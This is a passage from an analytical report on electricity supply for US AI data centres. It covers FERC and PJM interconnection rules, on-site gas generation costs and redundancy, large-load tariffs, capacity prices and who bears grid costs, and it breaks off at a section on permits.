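The method treats each region as if all its power plants and users were at a single point. A region may have 10 GW to spare while the one line that reaches a developer's site is full. The Duke researchers acknowledged this and presented their figures as a first estimate, not a plan for connecting particular sites. The local study therefore matters much more to a single applicant than the regional total does.

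Spare off-peak capacity also lets owners take plants and lines out of service for maintenance, which they normally do in spring and autumn. PJM's Christopher Pilong said at a FERC conference in October 2026 that the nearly constant demand of data centres makes it harder to keep the grid reliable in those seasons, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). The Duke calculation assumes that a system can supply its record peak for the relevant season in any hour, so it overstates the available capacity when some plants are shut for maintenance.

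The new users would also have to share the total available capacity. At the 0.5% level, the study found room for 18 GW in PJM, about 60% of the 30 GW that PJM expected data centres to add by 2030. Flexibility could therefore let many sites connect sooner, but PJM would still need new power plants.

In December 2025 the software company Camus Energy, the modelling firm encoord and a Princeton University laboratory simulated the grid around six possible data centre sites in PJM. They found that a 500 MW campus could connect three to five years sooner if it accepted cuts to its grid supply and brought its own generating capacity to cover them. Camus sells software for managing flexible demand, so it has an interest in the result. But the simulation included the actual transmission lines, which answers the most serious objection to the Duke method, at least for those six sites.

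Whether AI data centres can reduce their load on request depends partly on software. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the company Emerald AI cut the power draw of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours during peak demand on the local grid. Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility, Salt River Project, took part. Emerald AI's software slowed or paused jobs that could tolerate it, such as some training and fine-tuning, and kept the others within their agreed performance limits.

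At about 1.4 kW per chip, the cluster drew less than half a megawatt, so a gigawatt campus would draw thousands of times as much power. The trial shows that a cluster running a mix of jobs can cut its power use by a quarter, which matches the average cut in the Duke study's 0.25% case. A campus running a single huge training job would have less choice about what to pause, though it could save its progress and stop entirely. In August 2025 Google agreed with the utilities Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce machine-learning work when their grids are under strain, an early sign that large companies will accept such terms in contracts.

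### The federal rules since October 2025

A developer can use flexible service only if the grid's rules allow it. In most of the US, those rules are in the grid operator's tariff, a document that sets prices and conditions and that FERC must find "just and reasonable".

On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a rarely invoked power to direct FERC to consider new national rules. The proposal would have standardised the procedures and contracts for connecting users above 20 MW across states, and let grid operators study a data centre together with a power plant beside it. It was an early notice inviting comments, so it had no immediate effect.

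FERC answered on 18 June 2026 with separate orders to six grid operators: PJM, SPP and those serving the Midwest, California, New York and New England. It chose this route because it found that ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). Each operator had 60 days to defend its tariff or propose a better one, and could request up to 90 more. FERC left the national proceeding open for possible action in regions without a grid operator, the law firm White & Case notes.

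In the PJM order, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts and not co-located with a power plant. A gigawatt campus on the grid would qualify. Its developer would get published application and study rules, which PJM's tariff lacks for large users, and a clearer account of upgrade costs. It could also choose a service that reflects how flexible it is willing to be. A power plant up to about two substations away could get a study that takes the campus into account, which might reduce the upgrades both need.

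Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) adds that applicants would sign a standard agreement with a minimum payment tied to the megawatts they request. Asking for 2 GW while planning to use 500 MW would therefore be expensive, which is likely to discourage speculation more than a study deposit does. FERC also told the operators not to disrupt existing deals and to allow time for deals close to signing.

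PJM was already working on its own plan, "connect and manage", which it explained to FERC in July (PJM, 2026). All large users could connect without waiting for new power plants, but those that did not bring enough new supply might have to reduce their draw before PJM cut anyone else.

FERC rejected most of this plan on 9 October 2026, including the interim service and the rules for users that bring their own capacity. It said the curtailment scheme intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reports that FERC kept two small parts and had frozen PJM's emergency auction for new power ten days earlier. The decision removed what might have been the quickest way onto the grid for PJM applicants without a power plant next door.

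The rejection is probably consistent with FERC's own call for flexible services in June. FERC had asked for services that customers could choose, whereas PJM's plan would have imposed cuts on users according to whether they had arranged new generation. Supplying retail customers is also largely a matter for the states.

PJM tried again on 16 November, when several other grid operators also filed reforms. Its "Fast Energization" proposal would study power plants and large users together and cut the process from two years to one. A quick first screening would give applicants an early idea of their costs, and they would then face stricter financial requirements sooner than they do now. Large users could also get interim service while grid upgrades are built. PJM asked FERC for a 60-day comment period and a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. The other operators focused on flexible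 load, rules for users that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, objects that PJM's single "mega queue" would slow both new power plants and new customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members buy large amounts of electricity, so the criticism comes from the applicants' side. It is plausible, because a data centre that now goes through its utility's planning could have to wait for a batch of unrelated power plants. If PJM meets its one-year target for the study, a developer facing a wait of five to seven years would still have four to six years to wait. The interim service may matter more than the faster study, because it lets the developer use the grid during construction.

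### Who has the authority

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power, and leaves retail sales to the states. A gigawatt data centre falls under both federal and state authority, because it is a retail customer that connects directly to the transmission grid.

FERC claims exclusive authority over the terms of transmission service on behalf of large users, the studies behind that service and the network upgrades it requires. It accepts that states regulate the terms of retail sales, decide which companies may sell power to a data centre, and control the project's siting and construction. In 2025, the Energy Department had asserted that FERC also has jurisdiction over the interconnection itself. FERC declined to decide how far its authority extends over other aspects of adding large loads, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional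 Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) cites analysts who think FERC's cautious June orders protect it, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its powers. Those powers have already been disputed over co-located load. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* recounts that FERC rejected several parties' argument that arrangements between data centres and power plants fall under state jurisdiction.

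FERC denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor asking for PJM to have the power to turn large users away, according to RTO Insider. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, agreed with the monitor that PJM had no way to manage the growth in load, but he opposed "rationing" connections and wanted PJM to bring new capacity online faster.

A developer needs a transmission arrangement that satisfies federal rules, and a supply contract and site that satisfy state rules. Approval at one level does not bind the other. FERC may still go further, since Commissioner David LaCerte said in June that the agency would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to find them (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

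### Texas

Most of Texas avoids this dispute. ERCOT's grid has only limited links to the rest of the country, so FERC does not regulate its transmission rates, and the state legislature and the Public Utility Commission of Texas can make the rules for large users themselves.

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, sets rules for new electricity users of 75 MW or more. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that it controls the site, give details of its backup generators, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. Sites that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility cut them off when ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, orders blackouts to protect the grid. In an emergency, ERCOT may also tell large users with enough backup generation to run it or reduce their demand.

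Texas law imposes a version of the requirement that FERC would not let PJM put in its tariff. The Texas obligation applies only in emergencies, so a developer there gives up less than it would under a flexible contract with regular cuts at peak hours. But the developer cannot avoid the obligation by bringing its own new power plant.

The queue is still long despite the law. In April 2026 ERCOT counted 445.8 GW of requests, more than five times Texas's August 2023 peak demand of 85.5 GW. The study fee is even smaller than SPP's deposits, and the disclosure rule doesn't cover requests in other states, so a developer can keep a place in line in Texas while it negotiates in Ohio or Indiana. ERCOT used to review large requests one at a time and had to repeat work whenever a neighbouring project changed. In early 2026 it proposed studying them in batches, so that each project's results would account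 for the others and applicants could learn at the same time how much power the grid can give them.

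## Building power plants for the data centre

A developer that can't wait for grid power can generate its own on site. Behind-the-meter power is generation on the customer's side of the grid connection, built mainly for that customer. Emergency diesel generators are also behind the meter, but they run only when the main supply fails.

Developers use these plants in three ways:

- **A bridge** powers the site until the grid arrives. In Sterling, Virginia, the local utility told Vantage Data Centers that a connection would take many years. The company has run the site on eight gas turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.
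- **A permanent plant with a grid connection** supplies much or all of the power, and the grid can cover a shortfall. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, give the example of a 1,000 MW data centre with a 1,200 MW plant and the right to import 250 MW. If the whole plant failed, the site would have to shed 750 MW or find it elsewhere.
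- **An off-grid site** has no grid connection at all. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will power 1.4 GW of computers with about 2.3 GW of gas engines.

A site can start off-grid and connect to the grid later. Meta's 366 MW plant in El Paso, Texas, will run off-grid for five years and may then join the local utility's system.

Few of these plants exist yet. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 59 American projects with about 90 GW of planned generation in mid-2026, but only about 2 GW was running, three-quarters of it at xAI's two Colossus sites. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders, but Haubert's *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (2026) expects on-site plants to serve only 22.5 GW of new data centre demand between 2026 and 2030. Even with a generous allowance for spare machines, 75 GW could serve about twice that demand. Either the forecast is too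 low, or many of the machines will start running after 2030 or never reach a data centre.

### Why an off-grid site needs spare machines

The American grid delivers power 99.93% of the time on average, or all but about six hours a year. It has thousands of generators, so others can cover for one that fails. An off-grid site needs its own spare generators. Engineers call a plant N+1 if it can carry the full load with one machine down, and N+1+1 if it has another machine to cover maintenance.

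The number of spares depends on the size of the machines. Suppose a site has a constant load of 1 GW, and each machine is available 95% of the time, after breakdowns and maintenance. If the load needs K machines and the owner installs N, the chance that enough of them are working is:

P = sum from i = K to N of [N! ÷ (i! × (N − i)!)] × 0.95ⁱ × 0.05ᴺ⁻ⁱ

The table shows the smallest N that matches the grid's 99.93%.

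| Size of each machine | Needed for 1 GW | Installed | Total capacity | Excess over the load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW (large turbine) | 3 | 6 | 2,400 MW | 140% |
| 50 MW (small turbine) | 20 | 26 | 1,300 MW | 30% |
| 11 MW (engine) | 91 | 104 | 1,144 MW | 14% |

The engine result is consistent with the plant at Shackelford County, where *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) attributes 10 to 17% of extra capacity to redundancy. The rest of the gap between 1.4 GW and 2.3 GW is mostly for cooling on hot days. The large-turbine result helps explain why Thomas found only one project planning to use large turbines on site. An owner could reduce the excess capacity, however, by backing up large turbines with small ones.

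The calculation assumes that machines fail independently, but a broken gas pipeline would stop all of them at once. An off-grid site may therefore also need a second pipeline or stored fuel. A training run can restart from saved progress, so a site used for training can accept more interruptions and buy fewer spares.

Spare generators don't solve the problem of sudden swings in demand. At xAI's first Colossus data centre, the chips' power draw jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such jumps strain a turbine's shaft, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb them. On the grid, the combined momentum of many spinning generators helps to absorb these swings.

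### Comparing the sources of power

Large gas turbines are the most efficient way to burn gas at scale. In a combined-cycle plant, their hot exhaust makes steam that drives a second turbine. Small turbines, many of them adapted from jet engines, are less efficient but are delivered sooner. Reciprocating engines, which work like car engines, use less fuel than small turbines. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

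The costs per megawatt-hour below are rough estimates. They assume that the owner must recover 10% of the capital cost each year, that the site draws 71% of its peak on average, and that gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (BTU):

cost per MWh = (capital cost per kW × 0.10 × kW installed per kW of peak load) ÷ (8.76 × 0.71) + fuel per MWh × gas price

The first three rows use the spare capacity calculated above. The fuel-cell ratio of 1.31 comes from a contract in which Bloom Energy, the main maker, will install 328 MW for the neocloud Nebius and guarantee about 250 MW. The capital costs come from Pandey and colleagues, except the range for large turbines, which is a rough figure for recent American plants.

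| Source | Wait for equipment | Installation | Capital cost per kW | Cost per MWh | CO₂ per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle turbines | About 5 years | 24 to 30 months | $2,000–2,500 | $103–122 | 0.34 tonnes |
| Small turbines | 12 to 36 months | Weeks for the quickest | $1,500–2,000 | $71–82 | 0.53 tonnes |
| Engines | 15 to 24 months | Up to 10 months | $1,700–2,000 | $65–71 | 0.45 tonnes |
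| Fuel cells | Depends on Bloom's output | Weeks | $3,000–4,000 | $89–110 | 0.34 tonnes |

Large turbines look expensive because the plant needs spare units as backup. If the grid provided the backup, the plant would need far fewer spares, and large turbines could be the cheapest of the four options.

The estimates leave out maintenance, batteries, switchgear and pipelines. Holbrook and colleagues put a complete off-grid plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. A one-gigawatt site uses 7.1 million MWh a year, so recovering 10% of the plant's cost each year adds $70 per MWh. Fuel for engines brings the total to about $104. Grid power costs $83 per MWh in Epoch AI's model, so generating its own power would cost the site roughly $150 million more a year, nearly 2% of its total yearly cost.

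Reliability depends more on the number of machines than on their type, but each type has weaknesses. Engines need frequent servicing, and a 2 GW plant would have hundreds of them. Fuel-cell stacks wear out after five or six years, and no one has yet run them at gigawatt scale. Fuel cells have cleaner exhaust, however, which makes air permits easier to obtain. In the plans for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, they would emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than the turbines they replaced.

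Solar panels with batteries need no gas and produce no exhaust. In Sparks, Nevada, Crusoe and Redwood Materials have run a small data centre since June 2025 on 12 MW of panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, equal to about 70 hours of downtime a year. Supplying a constant 1 GW would take at least 4 GW of panels, because panels in a sunny place average about a quarter of their rated output. It would also take about 16 GWh of batteries to last the night. At roughly $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kWh for batteries, the system would cost about $7 billion, or $82 per MWh, before any allowance for cloudy weeks. The panels would cover about 20,000 acres or more, compared with 875 for the whole Abilene campus.

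Nuclear plants run day and night without carbon emissions, but they will add little power for data centres in the next few years. The last two reactors completed in the US, at Vogtle in Georgia, took more than a decade and cost over $30 billion for 2.2 GW, about $14,000 per kW. Restarting a closed reactor is much cheaper. In 2024 Constellation planned to spend $1.6 billion, about $1,900 per kW, to restart its 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for Microsoft. But few closed reactors are fit to restart, and this one will supply Microsoft through the grid. Meta has also signed nuclear deals for its Prometheus campus in Ohio, but the plants under construction there will burn gas.

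### How long the manufacturers' queues are

GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large turbines, had a gas turbine backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Nine months earlier, it had reported 62 GW of orders and reservations. It plans to make 24 GW a year, so the backlog amounts to nearly five years of production.

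Caterpillar, which makes engines and small turbines, had orders worth $78 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost double the figure a year earlier (Owens, 2026, *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand*). That total includes its construction machinery. The permits and installations that Thomas reviewed included 3.9 GW of Bloom fuel cells, about two years of output even at the 2 GW a year Bloom hopes to reach by the end of 2026.

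Buyers in a hurry can pay to take over another customer's place in the turbine queue. Holbrook and colleagues found one turbine slot that was resold for 16% above its original price, or 46% above with all costs included. Some sellers are speculators who ordered turbines without a site for them.

The turbine shortage may be starting to ease. Prices have risen by 50% (Ehsan 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*), but in October GE Vernova's chief executive told investors that orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the supply of gas turbines and close substitutes will grow by more than 80% by 2030, to over 125 GW a year, according to Latitude Media. A developer that needs power in 2028 gains little from this, but one that pays a high premium for a late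 delivery slot may regret it.

### Anthropic's purchase of generators

In late September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators that OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, had ordered from Caterpillar about two years earlier. The Financial Times identified Anthropic as the buyer in November and called the deal the largest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* that Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, which needed money to complete its orders. Anthropic instead took over the orders and the installation work, but did not buy OnePWR itself.

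The price comes to:

$3.4 billion ÷ 1.7 million kW = $2,000 per kW

That is the top of the range Pandey and colleagues gave for engines in late 2025, including installation. ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026) notes that OnePWR had placed the orders before the recent price rise, so Anthropic may have paid a premium for early delivery. The comparison is loose because the reports don't break down the price or make the type of machine clear. Most mention only gas generators, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* mentions turbines in its headline but not in its description of the purchase. At Shackelford County's ratio of generation to IT power, 1.7 GW would support about 1 GW of computers.

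Buying the generators mainly saves Anthropic time. It expects them within two years, while a new order would go to the back of Caterpillar's queue, as Tom's Hardware points out. The purchase also solves a financing problem. Lenders want a tenant before they fund a power plant, tenants want a credible opening date, and the developer can't offer that date without paying deposits on equipment. An AI developer with enough cash can buy the equipment first and look for a site afterwards. No one has yet reported where Anthropic will put its generators.

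The purchase also fits the strategy in Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company wants to commit early to data centre capacity, which takes longer to arrive, and delay the larger spending on chips until it knows what it needs. Anthropic also warns in the filing that data centres will compete for the same gas and pipelines, and that transformers and substations can take years to obtain, and owning generators removes only one of these obstacles.

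### Does an earlier start justify the cost?

Critics object to the cost of gas, the pollution and the risk that the plant will stand idle once the data centre connects to the grid. Fuel prices matter most for inefficient generators. Each extra dollar per million BTU adds about $10 per MWh to the cost of power from small turbines and $6.50 to that from fuel cells. Contracts can also outlast the need for the plant. Meta has a ten-year agreement with Williams, a pipeline company, for a plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, and a grid connection could arrive well before it ends.

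Developers reply that a delay would cost them more. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt used to sell access to AI models can earn $100 billion a year at margins above 90%, enough to repay a $5 billion plant in 20 days. The estimate is an upper limit because AI developers also use many of their chips for research and training.

Computing rental gives a more cautious test. Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW in New Jersey, which is $11.6 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, a gigawatt earns $967 million a month. What the owner gains by opening a month sooner depends on the chips:

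- If the chips have already arrived and would otherwise sit idle, the owner gains the revenue minus about $50 million for electricity, or roughly $920 million a month. A $5 billion plant pays for itself after five and a half months.
- If the owner can delay buying the chips until the power is ready, it also avoids most other costs by waiting. Epoch AI puts the total cost at $8.5 billion a year, so the gain is ($11.6 billion − $8.5 billion) ÷ 12, or about $260 million a month. The plant then pays for itself after 19 months.

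Both results assume that the plant is worthless once the grid connection arrives, but the owner could sell the machines or use them in place of diesel backup, which would shorten the payback. They also assume that the site keeps earning at the same rate, though rents could fall as more computing becomes available.

An engine plant takes two to three years and a grid connection five to seven, so the plant gives a head start of at least two years, and the developers' reply holds even in the less favourable case. It fails if the plant is late. Project Jupiter's gas pipeline was due in August 2026, and its builder now promises it for February 2027. The developers' reply is also weaker where flexible service would bring grid power sooner without a full plant.

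The developer's calculation leaves out the harm to others. Engines supplying 7.1 million MWh a year would emit about 3.2 million tonnes of CO₂. At the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 in damage per tonne, the harm would be about $50 million a month, a fifth of the lower estimate of the developer's gain. The net harm is smaller because grid power also causes emissions. A carbon charge would therefore not change most developers' decisions, and it would not cover the harm from nitrogen oxides, which mainly affect people living nearby.

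## Who pays for new power lines and plants

A data centre that takes power from the grid shares lines and power plants with the grid's other customers. How much it adds to their bills depends on how the utility and its regulator divide the costs.

### How a utility recovers its costs

A regulated utility spends money first and recovers it through its rates. Regulators set the total it may collect in a year, the revenue requirement:

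revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + allowed return × investment not yet recovered

A $1 billion transmission line that lasts 40 years adds $25 million a year in depreciation. An allowed return of 7% adds another $70 million in the first year and less each year after. Regulators split the total among classes of customers, such as households and factories, largely according to each class's total energy use and its demand at peak hours. Each class's rate is its share divided by the amount of electricity it is expected to buy.

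A data centre can raise other customers' bills in two ways. First, the utility may build equipment for the site and charge part of the cost to everyone. If the data centre leaves early, the remaining customers have to cover what it no longer pays. Second, in regions with a market for generating capacity, the extra demand can raise the price that all customers pay for existing power plants.

A large customer can also lower bills by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 million MWh, an average of $50 per MWh. A 1 GW data centre running at 71% of its capacity buys another 6.2 million MWh. If serving it adds $100 million a year to the fixed costs, the average falls to $42 per MWh, but if it adds $500 million, the average rises to $57. The average falls only if the added costs are below about $310 million a year, so the same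 campus could help customers of a utility with spare capacity and hurt customers of one without it.

### The terms of a large-load tariff

A large-load tariff is a utility's special price and contract terms for very large users. It usually has four main protections for other customers:

- **A minimum payment**, which the customer owes even if it uses less power than it reserved.
- **A contract length**, which sets how many years the payments last.
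- **An exit fee** for leaving early.
- **Collateral**, such as cash or a bank guarantee, which the utility can claim if the customer fails to pay.

Ohio's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio to adopt such a tariff in July 2025. According to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*, it covers new data centres and expansions above 25 MW. The law firm Vorys lists a minimum payment of up to 85% of contracted capacity, compared with 65% before, and a contract with up to four years of build-up followed by at least eight more years. Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* explains that payments during the build-up are based on 50%, 65%, 80% and then 90% of the contracted load.

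Consider a customer that contracts for 1 GW, takes the full four years to build up, and closes at the end of year six. The tariff mainly concerns transmission, and the PJM average gives a rough price for that. Figures from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), by the company that acts as PJM's independent market monitor, imply that PJM's customers paid about $15.6 billion for transmission in the year to June 2026. Spread over a peak of about 160 GW, that is close to $100 million per gigawatt a year. If the 85% minimum applies to each year's share of the load, the customer owes:

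- build-up: 0.85 × $100 million × (0.50 + 0.65 + 0.80 + 0.90) = $242 million
- years 5 to 12: 0.85 × $100 million × 8 = $680 million
- full contract: $922 million

By the end of year six the customer has paid $412 million and still owes $510 million on its 12-year contract, and leaving early would do little to reduce that. Power Magazine reports that a customer may leave five years after the build-up ends, for a fee of 36 months of minimum charges. Under those terms, this customer would pay $255 million in minimum charges over three more years and then a $255 million exit fee, the same total as staying to year 12. Data Center Frontier puts the earliest exit at the end of year eight, which would save one year's payment, or $85 million.

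The $922 million may still not cover the equipment. Buckeye, the Ohio cooperative, reported a cost of $12 billion for new lines to serve 10 GW in Dominion's area. At that rate, this customer's share would be $1.2 billion before the utility's return. Other customers would pay the difference unless another large user took over the capacity, which is likely in a region where many are waiting. The tariff also lets a data centre transfer up to 25% of its load to another.

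A sum of $510 million is too small to affect whether the owner of a finished campus that cost about $38 billion closes it, but it matters much more to a speculator with an option on farmland and no tenant.

An exit fee protects other customers only if the utility can collect it. A company set up to own one campus may have nothing left when it fails, so collateral may protect them better. AEP Ohio requires more collateral from customers unless they have credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. Hyperscalers can probably meet that test, but neoclouds and small site developers probably can't.

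Ohio manufacturers opposed the tariff. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) cites testimony from the association's own expert that the tariff could add several billion dollars to customers' costs, and criticises the regulator for offering no analysis to show otherwise. The association represents large electricity users with their own bills to protect, but it is hard to verify how much other customers gain from such a tariff. As a safeguard, AEP Ohio must record exit fees and seized collateral as money it owes, with interest, which should stop it from collecting the same costs twice.

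### Capacity prices in PJM

A capacity market pays the owners of power plants to be available when demand peaks, separately from the energy they sell. PJM forecasts the peak, adds a reserve and buys that much capacity at auction. Every plant it accepts in an unconstrained region receives the same price, so when supply is tight, a small increase in demand raises the price of all the capacity.

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices and totals below. The last column comes from Monitoring Analytics and includes existing data centres and those PJM expected to open.

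| Delivery year | Price ($ per MW-day) | Auction total ($ billion) | Data centres in the forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 2.2 | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 14.7 | 7,927 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 16.1 | 11,993 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 16.4 | 17,071 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 16.4 | 21,470 |

Monitoring Analytics estimated the data centres' share by comparing each auction's total with what it would have been without them in the forecast. The difference was $6.3 billion, or 38% of the total, in the latest auction and $29.4 billion, or 46%, over the last four.

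These figures measure the increase in the auction total, part of which data centres pay themselves. The latest forecast includes 21.5 GW of data centre demand, about 13% of the forecast peak. If all of that demand arrives, data centres will pay roughly $2 billion of the $16.4 billion total, leaving other customers with about $4 billion of the $6.3 billion increase. If none of it arrives, other customers will pay the whole increase. Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the 2027/28 auction was for sites not yet built. PJM also warns that the auction total is not the total cost to customers, because some utilities own their plants or have contracts at other prices.

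A price cap makes the data centres' effect look smaller. PJM estimated that without the cap the latest auction would have cleared at about $555 per MW-day and cost $29.7 billion. The cap saved customers money in the short term, but PJM notes that it can discourage investment in new plants. Only 525 MW of new and upgraded generation cleared, and PJM fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability target. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) adds that uncertainty over data centre demand and PJM's reforms has made investors reluctant to build.

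Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, published by SemiAnalysis, they rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimated that the model's errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This doesn't refute the monitor's estimate, because either a better model or fewer data centres would probably have lowered prices. The two estimates overlap, so they can't be added together.

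In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per MWh, 50% more than a year earlier. PJM's market monitor attributes $11.11 of that price to data centres' effect on capacity prices. A household using 10 MWh a year would pay about $111 more a year, or $9 a month, if its supplier passed on the average cost. Data centres may also have raised energy and transmission costs, which the monitor's figure excludes (Utility Dive, 2026). Energy costs rose by $23.47 per MWh, more than half of the total increase in wholesale prices, so data centres' effect on capacity prices accounts for less than half.

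Consumer advocates in PJM's states and PJM's market monitor want the auction due in December 2026 postponed until PJM takes data centres out of its forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argue that holding it as planned could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily. Their concern is reasonable because utilities cut their forecasts of large loads this autumn.

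### Load growth and retail prices

US states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to see retail prices fall after inflation, while states with shrinking demand mostly saw them rise, according to a 2025 study by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. Prices fall in this way when the grid has spare capacity and new customers share its cost.

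The comparison has two weaknesses as a guide to gigawatt campuses. Cheap power attracts large users, so low prices may have caused some of the growth in demand. The average price can also fall without any household paying less. If existing customers buy 10 million MWh at 16 cents per kWh and a data centre buys 5 million at 8 cents, the average drops to 13.3 cents while everyone else's bill stays the same.

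The period also ended before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extends the data through 2025, covering only seven months of those prices, and describes the effects of load growth as varied. The national and PJM results are compatible because load growth lowered prices while there was spare capacity, which PJM no longer has.

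### The Louisiana plants

In Louisiana the utility owns power plants as well as lines, so its customers could pay for plants that a data centre no longer needs. Meta is building its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, in the north-east of the state. In August 2025 regulators approved three gas plants of 754 MW each to supply it, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). The Lens reports a 4 to 1 vote and a cost of $3.2 billion.

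Meta's contract with the utility, Entergy, lasts 15 years, about half the life of a gas turbine. If Entergy recovers the cost evenly over 30 years and Meta pays only for its 15, about $1.6 billion will remain unrecovered when the contract ends. The actual amount depends on contract terms that the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Louisiana Regulators Rush Approval of Entergy, Meta Gas-Powered Data Center Plan* (2025) calls opaque.

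BIZ Magazine reports that supporters of the deal told the commission the plants would be a gift from Meta if it left, because Entergy will need to replace ageing plants by 2041 anyway. The remaining $1.6 billion is about $700 per kW, compared with $2,000 to $2,500 for a new large gas plant today. Even a plant halfway through its life would be a bargain at that price if Entergy's other customers needed the power, but if they didn't, they could be paying for 2.3 GW of idle plants.

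Entergy told regulators that it can amend its agreement with Meta without their permission as long as it notifies them, according to News From The States. Burke, a critic of the deal, told the outlet that the commission had not historically made Entergy absorb such losses.

In March 2026 Entergy and Meta announced seven more gas plants totalling over 5,200 MW. Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026) reports that Meta will pay its full cost of service and that the companies expect the two agreements to bring other customers $2.65 billion in benefits. At $2,000 per kW, the new plants would cost more than $10 billion. If Meta again paid for only half of the plants' life, over $5 billion of that cost would remain, about twice the expected benefits.

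### What companies have promised

Microsoft and OpenAI said in January 2026 that they would pay their own way so that their data centres did not raise local electricity prices. Anthropic went further in February. It promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its sites and to cover any price increases it caused where new generation wasn't ready. On 4 March, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres, according to Utility Dive.

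| Cost | What companies promise | What others can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Lines and substations for a site | To pay for them | Payments under the tariff or contract, until it ends |
| Higher capacity prices | That bills won't rise, or that the company will cover the effect | Nothing in PJM, where data centres and households buy in the same auction |
| Plants that outlast a contract | Meta: its full cost of service | The contract's terms, which Entergy says it can change |

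Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that PJM's current rules make the White House pledge impossible to keep. He wants data centres to contract for their own generation, or else buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then stop paying for capacity that PJM buys to serve data centres that may never open.

Data centre companies could probably afford to refund the roughly $4 billion a year that falls on other customers. Spread over the 21.5 GW of data centres in PJM's forecast, it comes to about $200 million a year per gigawatt, a little over 2% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt campus. But PJM has no mechanism for collecting the money and passing it on to households, and FERC's October ruling against PJM's plan for users that bring their own capacity shows that such a mechanism would have to respect the states' authority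 over retail customers.

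## Permits, zoning and local opposition

A developer that has arranged a power supply still needs permission to build. In the US, county boards, state environmental agencies, water utilities and sometimes federal agencies each control one part of the project, and a refusal from any of them can stop the rest.

### The permissions a campus needs

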